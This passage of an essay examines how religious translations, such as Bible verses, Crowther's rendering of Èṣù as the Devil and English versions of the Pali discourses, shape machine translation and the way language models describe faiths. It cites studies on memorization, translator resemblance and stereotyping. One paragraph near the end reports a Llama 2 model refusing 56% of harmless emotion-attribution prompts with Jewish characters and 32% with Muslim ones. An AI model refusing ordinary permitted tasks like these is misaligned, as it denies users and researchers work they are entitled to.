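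Some of the imbalance may come from the software that sorts web pages by language. For many languages, the only clean examples it learned from were Bible verses, and Penedo and colleagues give this as one reason for their result. Such software may recognise a psalm but miss a football report in the same language.

Larger languages have more varied text, but a language can have many speakers and still have little text on the web. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but is not among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, which include Latin.

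### Tapirs and the sons of Gershon

*Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes an experiment on Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, that shows how training on Bible verses can affect a translation system. Researchers retrained copies of an existing German–English translator on different text. They trained one copy only on Bible verses, another on 3,155 sentence pairs drawn from stories, teaching materials and a dictionary, and a third on both.

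The researchers tested the copies on 300 sentences from the stories, teaching materials and dictionary. For "long ago there lived a giant", the Bible-only copy produced "there were two men in the crowd". The copy trained on both did best, so the verses helped even with sentences that had nothing to do with the Bible. But this copy also sometimes inserted biblical wording. For "he killed three tapirs", it wrote "he killed three of the jesus". The researchers identified possible biblical wording in 14 of its 300 outputs, although they thought some of these cases were doubtful. In a smaller sample of 15 sentences, they found biblical wording in every output from the Bible-only copy and in none from the copy trained without the Bible. They advised against releasing the copy trained on both for general use.

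This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two texts, because the researchers knew exactly what each copy had learned from. But it concerns stray phrases like "three of the jesus", which readers can spot at once. They would find it harder to notice if a model wrongly treated two gods as the same.

Many tests would not catch either problem. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) points out that earlier projects, including one covering more than 1,000 languages, trained their systems on Bible verses and then tested them on other Bible verses. A system could do well on such a test and still mistranslate the word for tapirs as "Jesus".

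Commercial systems have produced similar oddities. In 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that Google Translate turned the word "dog", repeated 19 times and entered as Maori, into a warning about the end times and "Jesus' return". Repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, produced phrases about cubits and the "sons of Gershon", who appear in the Book of Numbers. Alexander Rush, a Harvard computer scientist, explained that such a system learns to produce fluent text whatever it receives. When the input is meaningless, the output has to come from what the system learned in training. Rush and another specialist thought that Bible text could explain the results. Google declined to say whether it trained on religious texts.

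The effect is sometimes weaker. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports little bias in systems that learned to transcribe speech from readings of the New Testament, though Hutchinson found that it gives few details of how this was checked. Transcription also leaves less room for bias, because the recording largely determines the words. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) avoided the risk by leaving all religious text out of its training data for Indigenous languages.

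### How Èṣù became the Devil

Hutchinson cites an observation that a system can learn to translate "arise!" from parallel Bibles, but that they don't help with concepts specific to one culture. For Yoruba religious concepts, they may make the translations worse.

Èṣù is one of the chief gods of the Yoruba, who live mainly in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. Bewaji (1998), in *Olodumare*, describes him as a minister of the supreme being, Olodumare, and says that Èṣù makes sure people get the reward or punishment their actions deserve. He is also a trickster. In one story he walks between two devoted friends in clothes that are red on one side and black on the other. They argue about which colour the stranger wore, and the argument ends their friendship.

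Samuel Ajayi Crowther used the name of the Yoruba god Èṣù for the Devil. As OkayAfrica's *Esu is Not the Devil* recounts, kidnappers took Crowther from his Yoruba town in 1821, when he was a boy, and British troops later freed him from a slave ship. He became a missionary and the first African bishop in the Anglican Church. His *Vocabulary of the Yoruba language*, which the Church Missionary Society published in 1843, equates Èṣù with the Devil, as does the Yoruba Bible he and his colleagues completed in the 1880s. Ogunbiyi and Olusola (2022), in *Understanding the Bible in the Nigerian Context*, find that the several Yoruba Bibles published since then all keep Èṣù for Satan.

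Crowther had alternatives to Èṣù. Yoruba already had *bìlísì*, from Iblis, the Quran's name for the devil, and the translators used it in the Lord's Prayer, where the English has "deliver us from evil". Elsewhere they sometimes wrote *Sàtánì*. But Èṣù was not an absurd choice. A Yoruba saying asks him to leave the speaker alone and trouble someone else's child, so people evidently feared him.

Like the missionaries who borrowed a Chinese name for God, a preacher can use Èṣù's name for the Devil without claiming that Èṣù *is* the Devil. But a two-way dictionary equates the two, and so, in effect, does a set of paired verses. The Yoruba Bible has no stories about Èṣù as the Yoruba knew him. His name appears only where the English has "devil" or "Satan", so a system that learned Yoruba from these verses alone would have no evidence for any other translation.

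### The correction that came undone

In October 2015 the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina drew the Yoruba linguist Kola Tubosun into a Facebook discussion about why Google Translate gave "Èṣù" for "Devil" and "Satan". Tubosun replied that Google's engineers had probably taken their data from the Bible. He gives a fuller account in YorubaName's *“Èṣù” isn't “the Devil”; But You Knew That Already*.

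Later that year Tubosun went to work at Google, on a different project. In January 2016 he asked his Facebook followers to suggest better translations and persuaded the Google Translate engineers to make the change. About a week later, the system left "Èṣù" untranslated and translated "devil" as *Bìlísì*, "Satan" as *Sàtánì* and "demon" as *ànjọ̀nú*, another word from Arabic. A year or so after he left the company, people told him that the system was equating Èṣù with the Devil again. He returned to Google in February 2019 as a linguist for African languages, and his changes came back.

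Tubosun doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps the engineers had corrected the output without changing the training data, so a newly trained version of the system relearned the old equation.

Followers of the traditional religion were campaigning over the same word. According to Global Voices' *The Yoruba campaign to correct a 140-year-old localization error*, they began in 2014 and chose 24 December as their day for public education, using the hashtag #EsuIsNotSatan. In 2024 they walked through Lagos, Osogbo and other cities with placards and gave public lectures. Ifadola Afofun, a priest who took part, credits the campaign with changing Google's translation. Tubosun doesn't mention the campaign in his account. It was already under way when the question reached him, so it may have prompted the question, but this isn't clear from either account.

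### Did Google learn it from the Bible?

Tubosun was guessing when he blamed the Bible. He wasn't yet working at Google, and he doesn't report checking the training data after he joined. His guess is reasonable, because parallel text in Yoruba is scarce. When Kudugunta and colleagues gathered public parallel text for their own translation system, they found less for Yoruba than for any other language that had some.

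But Google's system could also have learned to equate Èṣù with the devil from ordinary Yoruba writing, such as newspapers, sermons and film subtitles, without training on any Bible verses. OkayAfrica reports that Yoruba Christians have used the two names interchangeably since the nineteenth century. Tubosun describes families with names like Èṣùbíyìí ("Èṣù gave birth to this") changing them to Olúbíyìí, which removes the god's name.

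Some Yoruba scholars have also defended equating Èṣù with Satan. P. A. Dopamu argued in a 1986 book that the two are the same, partly because the Christian and Muslim scriptures say so and partly because the Yoruba seem to have accepted it. Bewaji answers that widespread acceptance does not make a translation accurate, since "a lie repeated often enough easily takes on a garb of truth". He also finds nothing in the tradition like Lucifer's rebellion against God. Èṣù mostly carries out Olodumare's will.

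Bewaji has the better argument about the god, but that doesn't settle what a translation system should do, because a mistaken use of a word can become one of its meanings. When a pastor in Lagos warns a congregation about Èṣù, "the Devil" is the right English, and leaving the name in Yoruba would hide the pastor's meaning. In a verse of Ifá, the Yoruba system of divination, "the Devil" would be a serious error. Someone who types only "Èṣù" gives the system no context to distinguish the two uses, so it has to fall back on a default, which was the Christian meaning before Tubosun's correction.

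The equation in Google Translate probably goes back to Crowther, whether the system learned it from his Bible or from people who grew up with that Bible. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a translator's choice can last more than 170 years and end up in software, but weak evidence about which training text it came from. It is also a poor example of a Western translator's outlook, because Crowther was Yoruba, although he was translating for a British missionary society. The journalist Remi Oyeyemi claims that Crowther slandered the god on purpose, as revenge on his own people for their part in the slave trade.

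### What current models know

A chatbot answering in English has also learned from writing that disputes equating Èṣù with Satan, perhaps including Bewaji's article and coverage of the campaign. It may well explain that Èṣù is not Satan and still translate the name from Yoruba as "the Devil". There seems to be no published test of whether current language models do this.

The closest test concerns the Igbo, another large Nigerian people. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) wrote questions in six areas from Igbo cultural sources and had native speakers check them. The models wrote fluently but knew little about the culture. Most did badly even in English, and their knowledge was not significantly worse when the questions were in Igbo. Uzor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding.

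These results point to ignorance more than to an inherited Christian framing. Asking models about Ekwensu, a close Igbo parallel to Èṣù, could help distinguish between these explanations. Bewaji quotes the scholar E. Onuoha, who says that Christians turned Ekwensu into Satan, although Igbo religion had no being who did only evil. If a model confidently and repeatedly called Ekwensu the Devil, it would be more likely to have learned the Christian version than to know too little.

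## Can a particular translator be recognised in a model's own translations?

The researchers who found "jesus" in their Guarani results knew exactly what each copy of their system had been trained on. Nobody outside the companies that make Claude and Gemini knows this about those models, so researchers compare the models' English translations with those of published translators. The Pali discourses suit this method because three people have published recognisably different translations of many of them.

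### Measuring the distance to three translators

Metzger and Phophichit built their benchmark, PaliBench, from discourses that Bodhi, Sujato and Ṭhānissaro have all translated. Sujato's text comes in numbered segments that match the Pali. The other two wrote continuous prose, so a language model cut it into matching pieces. A program then searched for each piece in the translator's original file and found about 95%, either word for word or after tidying details such as punctuation and spacing. Metzger and Phophichit discarded passages that were incomplete, very short or nearly identical to others, leaving 1,700 of the 4,003.

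In early 2026, ten models translated every passage into English without examples or the rest of the discourse. Metzger and Phophichit computed an embedding for each version. The nearest translator for a passage is the one whose version has the highest cosine similarity to the model's.

They also measured how far each model's translations were from the three translators as a group. They averaged the translators' embeddings, entry by entry, to get a centroid, and defined a translation's drift as 1 minus its cosine similarity to that centroid. The three translators have an average drift of 0.043, and a model's normalised drift is its drift divided by that figure. A machine translation with a drift of 0.10 therefore scores about 2.3, which makes it an outlier because the threshold is 2.0.

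A score of 2.0 sounds like twice the normal human disagreement, but it is quite ordinary. Each of the three translators helped to set the centroid, which pulls it towards them. Imagine a fourth translator whose work resembles each of theirs exactly as much as they resemble one another, which is 0.875 on average. If every embedding has length 1, the centroid has a length of

√((1 + 2 × 0.875) / 3) ≈ 0.957.

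The average similarity of the original three to the centroid is also 0.957, which gives the drift of 0.043 that Metzger and Phophichit report. A competent fourth translator would have an average similarity of 0.875 / 0.957, or 0.914. That is a drift of 0.086 and a normalised drift of 2.0, which is exactly the outlier threshold.

Nine of the ten models crossed that line in fewer than 20% of passages, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 3.4%. Most models therefore stay closer to the three translators than another independent human translator probably would. They may have learned from these translations, or they may make fewer personal choices than a human.

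### Eight models come closest to Bodhi

The table shows how often each translator was the nearest of the three.

| Model | Sujato | Bodhi | Ṭhānissaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 7.8% | 73.5% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.3% | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 69.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.1% | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12.6% | 64.0% | 23.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 62.6% | 23.8% |
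| GLM-4.7 | 13.6% | 63.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3% | 69.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.1% | 44.5% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.6% | 39.4% | 11.9% |

Eight of these models match Bodhi most closely, but they may not have learned their Pali from him. His translations also lie closest to the centroid, with a drift of 0.037, compared with 0.043 for Ṭhānissaro and 0.048 for Sujato. A model that wrote middle-of-the-road translations would tend to match him most even if it had never processed his work.

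The same thing happens with the human translators. Sujato's and Ṭhānissaro's translations each resemble Bodhi's more than they resemble each other, so Bodhi would look like the main influence on both. Sujato did consult Bodhi's translations, but the method could produce this result even if he hadn't.

Metzger and Phophichit recognise the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result. They suspect that models favour the most conventional, academic style available. They could be right, because Bodhi's lead over Ṭhānissaro is small. Averages over the whole benchmark can't settle this, but it would help to know how often Bodhi's version of a passage is the closest of the three to the centroid. If it is closest about 70% of the time, his central position could account for the whole result, but if the figure is 40%, the eight models share a preference for something in his English.

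### Why Claude and Gemini resemble Sujato

Averaging does not explain the last two rows of the table. Sujato is the farthest of the three translators from the centroid, yet Claude Opus 4.5's translations were closest to his more often than to anyone else's, and Gemini 3 Pro's were closest to his almost as often as to Bodhi's. Both models matched Ṭhānissaro least often, although he is nearer the centroid than Sujato is.

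A model's translations may resemble Sujato's because it learned from them. They are free to copy and already matched to the Pali, which makes them ideal material for learning to translate. But Sujato writes plain, modern English, and so do chatbots, because their developers train them to be easy to read. A model could therefore arrive at a similar style without having learned from him. Metzger and Phophichit mention both explanations, and their data fit either one.

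Gemini 3 Flash, Google's faster and cheaper model, matched Sujato in only 17.3% of passages. If the two Gemini models learned from much the same text, exposure alone can't explain the difference between them. Larger models generally memorize more, so a smaller model could retain less from the same exposure.

Counting words would be more informative than comparing embeddings, which are nearly identical for "monks" and "mendicants". Few people use "mendicants" in conversation, so a general preference for plain English would hardly lead a model to choose it. If Claude writes "mendicants" wherever Sujato does, it very probably learned to do so from his text or from writing based on it. A preference for plain English would be the better explanation if Claude used "monks" in informal sentences. Metzger and Phophichit have published the models' translations, so anyone can check.

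### When a model departs from all three

A model that could only repeat published translations should make errors when it departs from them. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) tested this with four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which translated the same 1,700 passages. The study measured drift as the straight-line distance between embeddings, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Three other models then judged the 1,203 translations with a normalised drift above 1.5. The judges were given the Pali and the three human versions, but not the name of the model that had written each translation.

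They accepted 865 of the 1,203 translations as valid and found minor errors in 169 and major errors in another 169. Major errors became more common with distance, from 8% of translations at distances between 1.5 and 2.0 to 52% of those above 3.0.

Two verses show why measuring a translation's drift can't replace reading it. In one, the daughters of Māra, the tempter who tries to stop the Buddha, find their father dejected after a failure. They promise to catch the man who caused it and bring him back bound like a forest elephant. One model's translation, which had a drift of 2.48, had them promise to bind their father instead. In the other verse, a deity urges a young monk called Samiddhi to enjoy himself while he can, and Samiddhi replies that he doesn't know how much time he has. One model's version of his reply was compressed and a little stiff, and had a higher drift of 4.67, but both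 the judges and a member of the research team with formal training in Pali judged it correct.

GPT-5.5 produced 20 translations with a drift above 3.0, meaning that their wording was far from that of Bodhi, Sujato and Ṭhānissaro, and the judges found no major error in any of them. It would be difficult for a model to produce such translations by reciting one of these translators. This is the best evidence from the Pali studies that models have some real skill in the language.

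However, the judges missed a third of the major errors and about half of all errors in 300 translations that one of the researchers had labelled. They also judged each translation with the three human versions beside it, so a reading that all three translators reject, but that a Burmese commentator might defend, could easily count as a mistake.

In a larger study later in 2026, Metzger had three models translate 15,493 passages. From a sample that other models judged, he estimated that 2.9% of the translations had major errors and 9.3% had minor ones. Errors were most likely in passages with rare words and few stock phrases. The fifth of the translations with the most unusual Pali by this measure contained about half of the major errors.

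This could reflect skill or memorization. Stock phrases are easier to learn because they recur often in Pali, but translators also repeat them in English, so a model has had many chances to memorize the translation. The study can't separate the two because Sujato has translated every passage in it.

### A book with no English translation

Separating them requires a text with no English translation that a model could have been trained on. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, found one in *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, an untranslated work by the second-century Greek physician Galen that consists mostly of recipes for plasters. Galen's *On Mixtures*, a treatise on the hot, cold, wet and dry in living bodies, has two recent English translations.

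They took ten passages of about 215 words from each book and had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini translate them. Specialists then marked the errors in all 60 translations without knowing which model had written which. A translation started with 100 points and lost

100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words.

One critical error in a passage of 215 words therefore costs nearly 12 points.

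The models' translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2, and those of the drug book 79.9. The models had an existing translation to remember only for *On Mixtures*, but two passages of the drug book account for most of the gap. Both are full of minerals, plants and other ingredients, and more than 40% of their vocabulary is rare in Greek literature, compared with at most 24% for any other passage in either book. ChatGPT scored zero on one of them. Without these two passages, the drug book averaged 91.4, 3.8 points below *On Mixtures*.

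The models translated ordinary Greek prose nearly as well when it had no earlier English translation, which is strong evidence of skill. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the two books also differ in subject. The standard edition of the drug book prints a Latin translation with the Greek, so a model's training data might have included the contents in Latin.

BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts how many runs of one to four words also occur in a human translation. It was 49% lower for the drug book than for *On Mixtures*, and leaving out the most difficult passages hardly changed that. Zainaldin and colleagues take this as partial support for memorization, since the models' *On Mixtures* seems to share more phrasing with published English than their general accuracy would explain. But they compared *On Mixtures* with two human translations and the drug book with only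 one, which a member of the team had written for the study. A second translation gives a model more chances to match, so it probably accounts for some of the gap.

In the same study, measures based on shared words placed the models' translations of *On Mixtures* closer to Ian Johnston's published version in 67% to 73% of comparisons. COMET, a program trained on human ratings of translation quality, placed them closer to the version by P. N. Singer and P. J. van der Eijk in 77%. The nearest translator can therefore depend on the measure. PaliBench's ranking of Bodhi, Sujato and Ṭhānissaro uses only one embedding model, so it needs checking with other measures before anyone relies on it.

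The models' BLEU scores were between 13 and 36 against either translation of *On Mixtures*. Zainaldin and colleagues would expect word-for-word copying to score above 50. On the Pali passages, four models scored above 50, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 63. The comparison is rough, because the Pali passages were scored against three human translations and Pali's stock phrases make matches easier. Still, such heavy overlap makes it likely that some models have learned a good deal of published English wording for the Pali discourses.

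Another way to test for memorization is to ask for something that published translations leave out. Japanese readers traditionally translated classical Chinese by adding small marks that show the order to read the characters in. In *Translation via Annotation*, Li and Cao (2025) asked four models to translate Chinese sentences into Japanese, and separately to add the marks. The sentences came from a public website that also gives their Japanese translations. All four models translated well, but GPT-5.2 scored only 50 out of 100 for getting the reading order exactly right, and DeepSeek scored 62. A small model that Li and Cao trained for the task scored 95.

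Li and Cao suspect that the models' training data included the translations but few examples of the marks. Their results also suggest a less damning explanation, that a model may have learned the right order but had little practice with the notation. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90 on the marks, and 94 when Li and Cao derived them from its translations instead.

It may not be possible to separate a model's memory of existing translations cleanly from its skill at translating. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models (2024)* argues that a model's ability to repeat text is entangled with its general ability to use language. Similarly, a student who learned Pali by reading Bodhi's English beside the original would find it hard to say which sentences they had translated and which they had remembered.

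### Recognising a book in another language

To recall Bodhi's English when given a Pali passage, a model has to connect the two languages. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of connection with 20 English novels. They used the original text, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and new machine translations into six languages in which they could find no published version, including Yoruba and Tahitian. A model had to name the book and its author from a short passage, or fill in a character's name that the researchers had removed.

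| GPT-4o's task | English original | Published translation | New translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the book and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Fill in the missing name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o could not have learned the new translations, so it must have connected them with what it had learned from other languages. But recognising a novel is far easier than recalling its details, and much of the recognition depended on names. Across all the models, hiding one character's name cut average recognition of new translations from 36.5% to 6.7%.

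A Pali verse that names Māra or Samiddhi would help a model in the same way. The model might recognise the verse and recall what happens next, or even a published translation, though Srivastava and colleagues did not test translation. Someone could test it by editing the source. If the Pali verse about Māra's daughters were changed to mention a horse instead of an elephant, a model that was translating the text would write "horse", while one that relied on memory might still write "elephant".

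Memorization can be tested more directly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models (2025)* calculates how likely a model is to continue a passage with the exact next 50 tokens of the book. The results depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly 80% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 800 tokens of the novel to continue from, but only about 12.5% when given 50. A model that fails to complete a single line of Legge may therefore still have memorized much of his book. Some models had also memorized particular passages from books they had otherwise hardly memorized, perhaps because other sources had quoted those passages.

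Exact matching misses slightly altered copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search (2026)* includes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. This matters for translations because people often post them with a word or two changed, as with the copy of Bodhi's first sermon that has "monks" for "bhikkhus". But a looser test could mistake independent translations for copies, since two people who translate the same stock phrase may also differ by only a word or two. Researchers would need to know how often human translators come that close by chance.

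When a text has many translations, each one may also be harder for a model to memorize. *Multilingual in Name Only? (2026)* compares the originals of twelve well-known stories with versions that three models generated. All three reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", which hardly varies between tellings. They did worse on a fable that circulates in many versions, which the study attributes to the lack of a dominant version in the training text. If so, a model may be able to recount the events of the Gita accurately but reproduce any one translator's wording only roughly. Twelve stories are a small sample, though, and a translation that is copied far more than its rivals, as Legge's Analects probably is, could be an exception.

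### Fewer voices

Bodhi, Sujato and Ṭhānissaro disagree about how to translate words that are central to Buddhist doctrine. English translations of *saṅkhāra*, for example, include "formations", "fabrications" and "volitional activities", which suggest rather different views of how the mind works. Metzger and Phophichit worry that models will replace such disagreements with a single average voice, which they call "interpretive flattening". The risk is greatest for texts that no human has translated, because readers would have no human translation to compare with the model's.

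The drift scores give this worry some support. In the study of four newer models, the imaginary fourth translator would have a normalised drift of about 1.4, while the models averaged between 1.11 and 1.39. The models stay nearer the middle than an independent human probably would, although the difference is negligible for Grok 4.3.

This doesn't show that the models all sound alike, since Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differ clearly in which translator they resemble. Readers can also use more than one model. Most people who read a human translation read only one, so they too get a single voice. But a human translation has the translator's name on the cover and usually an introduction explaining their choices, while a chatbot's translation normally comes with neither.

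A better measure of flattening would compare the models with one another. If ten models all write "formations" where three translators use three different words, the models have narrowed the range of readings, even if each translation is accurate.

### From wording to doctrine

Even a clear match with one translator would not show that a model had inherited that translator's view of Buddhism. Samiddhi says he goes for alms *abhutvā*, from a verb that can mean to eat or to enjoy. Sujato translates this as "before eating", while Bodhi has "without enjoying" and Ṭhānissaro "not having enjoyed". The stiff machine translation has "without having enjoyed", which matches Bodhi and Ṭhānissaro's reading and makes Samiddhi's reply mainly about pleasure. But a model could have taken that meaning from a dictionary or, if it recognised the story, from the deity's temptation just before.

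Comparing translations by their embeddings makes the problem worse, because a translation that followed Sujato's sentences closely but used Bodhi's word for the one term that matters to the doctrine would probably count as a match for Sujato.

PaliBench's choice of translators also limits the possible answers. It does not include Thomas Rhys Davids's translations, so no model could be found closest to him. Its three translators all came to Theravada Buddhism from outside. If they share an assumption that a Victorian scholar or a Sri Lankan villager would not, comparing the three can't reveal it. A model could learn that assumption from all of them without resembling any one more than the others.

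A more convincing test would look for a translator's choices in texts they never translated. Ṭhānissaro translates *dukkha* as "stress", while Bodhi and Sujato use "suffering". Suppose a model translated a Pali commentary that has never appeared in English, and used "stress" throughout even though the prompt didn't mention Ṭhānissaro. It could not be reciting his translation, because none exists, so it would have learned his reading of the word and applied it to a new text.

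## How do models describe these traditions when people ask about them?

Many more people ask a chatbot what a verse means, what a festival is for or what Buddhists believe than ask it to translate Pali. The model answers these questions with a description of its own.

ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week over the year covered by an analysis OpenAI published in October 2026, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism, which is still 700,000 requests a week. Translations matter most directly for the 22 million weekly requests about religious texts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people ask ChatGPT to explain difficult passages and find commentaries, help that a translator's notes also provide.

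The shares don't show how many Muslims or Buddhists use ChatGPT. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be asking about other people's faiths. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where many Buddhists live. The five shares also add up to only 86%, and neither news report gives a figure for Confucianism, Daoism or African religions. *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (Tejeda y Moreno, 2026) asks how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths. It is also unclear how the company counts requests about traditions that have lost their religious label in English. If someone wants a mindfulness exercise or a line of Rumi for a wedding, a classifier could easily file the request under health or poetry.

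### Answers that leave religion out

People also ask chatbots about problems that many of them would take to a priest or an imam. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) studied these questions in May 2026. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that its researchers asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. They also asked 1,125 American adults, who gave ten ratings each on average, whether they would expect religion to appear in the answers.

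The models brought up religion in only 5% to 16% of their answers, according to the Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*. The people surveyed thought religious ideas would be relevant at least 45% of the time. One of the consortium's papers calls this gap "omissive bias", according to OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism*.

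This gap is between models and Americans, and a survey in Denmark or Japan might have found a smaller one. The consortium also has a stake in the subject, since its members are four religious universities. Sinai and Synapses, a group that brings religion and science together, traces the idea to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. CEFE-AI (2026) says it is not trying to convert anyone. Leaving God out of a reply to a grieving stranger may simply be tactful, and the researchers allow for this. They want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it.

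Old translations are an unlikely cause of the models' neutral answers. If they had any effect, they would make the answers less neutral, since Legge used "God" in books where other missionaries wanted "Supreme Ruler". Post-training is a better explanation, because a developer with customers of every faith and none has good reason to reward neutral answers. CEFE-AI also tested how 14 models represent different religions and found that the models favour some, including Catholicism. That too looks more like a general preference than something they learned from translators of Asian texts.

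### Compassion for Buddhists, ahimsa for Hindus

An older study comes closer to the content of the traditions. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told seven models to play a person of a given religion, described an event such as "When my grandmother died", and asked for the main emotion that person would feel. The 7,586 events came from an international survey in which people recalled times they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The models played devout, practising and merely cultural versions of Jewish, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu characters, plus one character with no religion. Using three wordings of the instructions, the researchers collected just over three million answers.

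Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model did so for about half of the events. When it played a practising Hindu, about two thirds of its answers were either *ahimsa* (the principle of non-violence) or *dharma* (duty and right conduct), neither of which is an emotion. Answers for Catholics covered a wider mix of emotions, with a good deal of sorrow. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models strongly stereotype Hinduism and Buddhism and represent the main religions of Europe and the United States with more nuance.

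Compassion is a reasonable guess about what a Buddhist would feel, and the researchers consider whether the models' answers simply reflected knowledge of Buddhism. They object that Buddhists are supposed to cultivate four such qualities, and the models seldom named the other three (loving-kindness, joy and equanimity). One Llama 2 model did answer "equanimity" for about a fifth of the events, but that is still a very narrow picture of how Buddhists feel.

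The evidence for Hindus is harder to interpret. The newer Llama 3 models switched from non-violence to *krodha* (anger), and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues take the reversal as a sign of shallow understanding. But many of the events were times people remembered being angry, so "anger" was often the right answer. The models may only have translated it into Sanskrit because the prompt told them to be Hindu. Similarly, one of them often gave Jewish characters "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining.

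These answers don't seem to reflect translators' influence, since translators mostly replace terms like *ahimsa* with English, as Purohit Swami did. *Ahimsa* became famous in English largely through Gandhi, and a model could learn it from any glossary, yoga website or school textbook. The study is better evidence of stereotyping in general than of translators' influence.

Developers have also long since replaced the models in the study. One Llama 2 model refused to answer 56% of prompts with a Jewish character and 32% of those with a Muslim one, whereas the larger Llama 3 model almost never refused. GPT-4o, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, never refused and used hardly any religious vocabulary. Its answers differed little between religions, except that it still associated Buddhists with compassion. Developers can evidently change some of this quickly, although the change from *ahimsa*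 to plain English may only have made the stereotype undetectable by a one-word test.

### Weddings, markets and temples

A story reveals more than a single word does, because the model has to supply the names, food, music and prayers. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts asked for a story, while others included the previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, which gave the model a chance to vary. Half the prompts also asked for the main characters' caste where it was relevant. The researchers worked out the religion in each story from details such as a mosque or the name of a god, and compared the totals with official population figures.

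In the stories Seth and colleagues studied, Hindus and the higher castes appeared more often than their share of the population would justify. Religions other than Hinduism and Islam rarely came up, and asking for a different story helped only sometimes. The researchers call this pattern "winner-takes-all", meaning that a small advantage in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output, though they had to infer what the training data contained.

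A low temperature can exaggerate a majority in this way, but Seth and colleagues kept the default settings, and OpenAI's default temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. If Seth and colleagues are right about the training data, the exaggeration was already in the model, and post-training may have put it there by rewarding the most typical kind of story. A translator's framing, too, would need only a modest lead in the corpus to become nearly the only one users encounter.

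The stories alone don't show where the imbalance came from. Brahmins, the priestly caste, wrote the Sanskrit manuals behind many early English accounts of Hindu ritual, so translations could have contributed. So could newspapers, films and novels that present a prosperous Hindu wedding as the normal one. Comparing the ceremonies in the stories with the household rites in Müller's series would help identify the source, because modern weddings differ from the manuals in many ways.

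In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) relied on readers instead of population figures. They had six models write 540 stories, some in English and some in Indian languages. They then recruited 108 people from 71 places across India, who each read five stories set in a place they knew well and marked anything that misrepresented it. The readers found something wrong in 88% of the stories and marked more than five problems per story on average.

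That figure includes spelling mistakes, bad grammar and holes in the plot, so it is less damning than it sounds. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common problem in the English stories, but they averaged only 0.8 per story. The readers also had no human-written stories for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi might make several mistakes about a village in Kerala too.

The kinds of mistake are more revealing than the total. To develop their categories, Bhagat and colleagues had first shown stories by GPT-4 to 24 people at an Indian academic institution. One story had stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, where meat would offend worshippers. Another called the priest of a Kerala temple "Father Thomas". A third had Carnatic music, the classical music of the whole of south India, playing around a Kerala temple in the morning, where a reader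 expected the local temple style, *sopanam*. One participant said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked errors into separate questions, and the models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly. So missing information can't explain most of the mistakes in English. A question about food near the Golden Temple directs the model to the relevant detail, a cue it doesn't get when writing a story. It may have the right information and still write the version familiar to outsiders.

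Gemini 2.5 Pro included the most cultural details of any model, about 87 per story, and got 4.5% of them wrong. Aya, which its developers designed to be multicultural, included fewer and got 11.4% wrong. A model can therefore be more accurate without including fewer cultural details.

These errors, including the one about chicken tikka, are more likely to come from travel writing, restaurant menus and other people's fiction than from translations of the classics. But the study weakens the common assumption about translated texts that a model with a one-sided picture of a tradition must lack information about the other side.

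### When two copies of Claude talk

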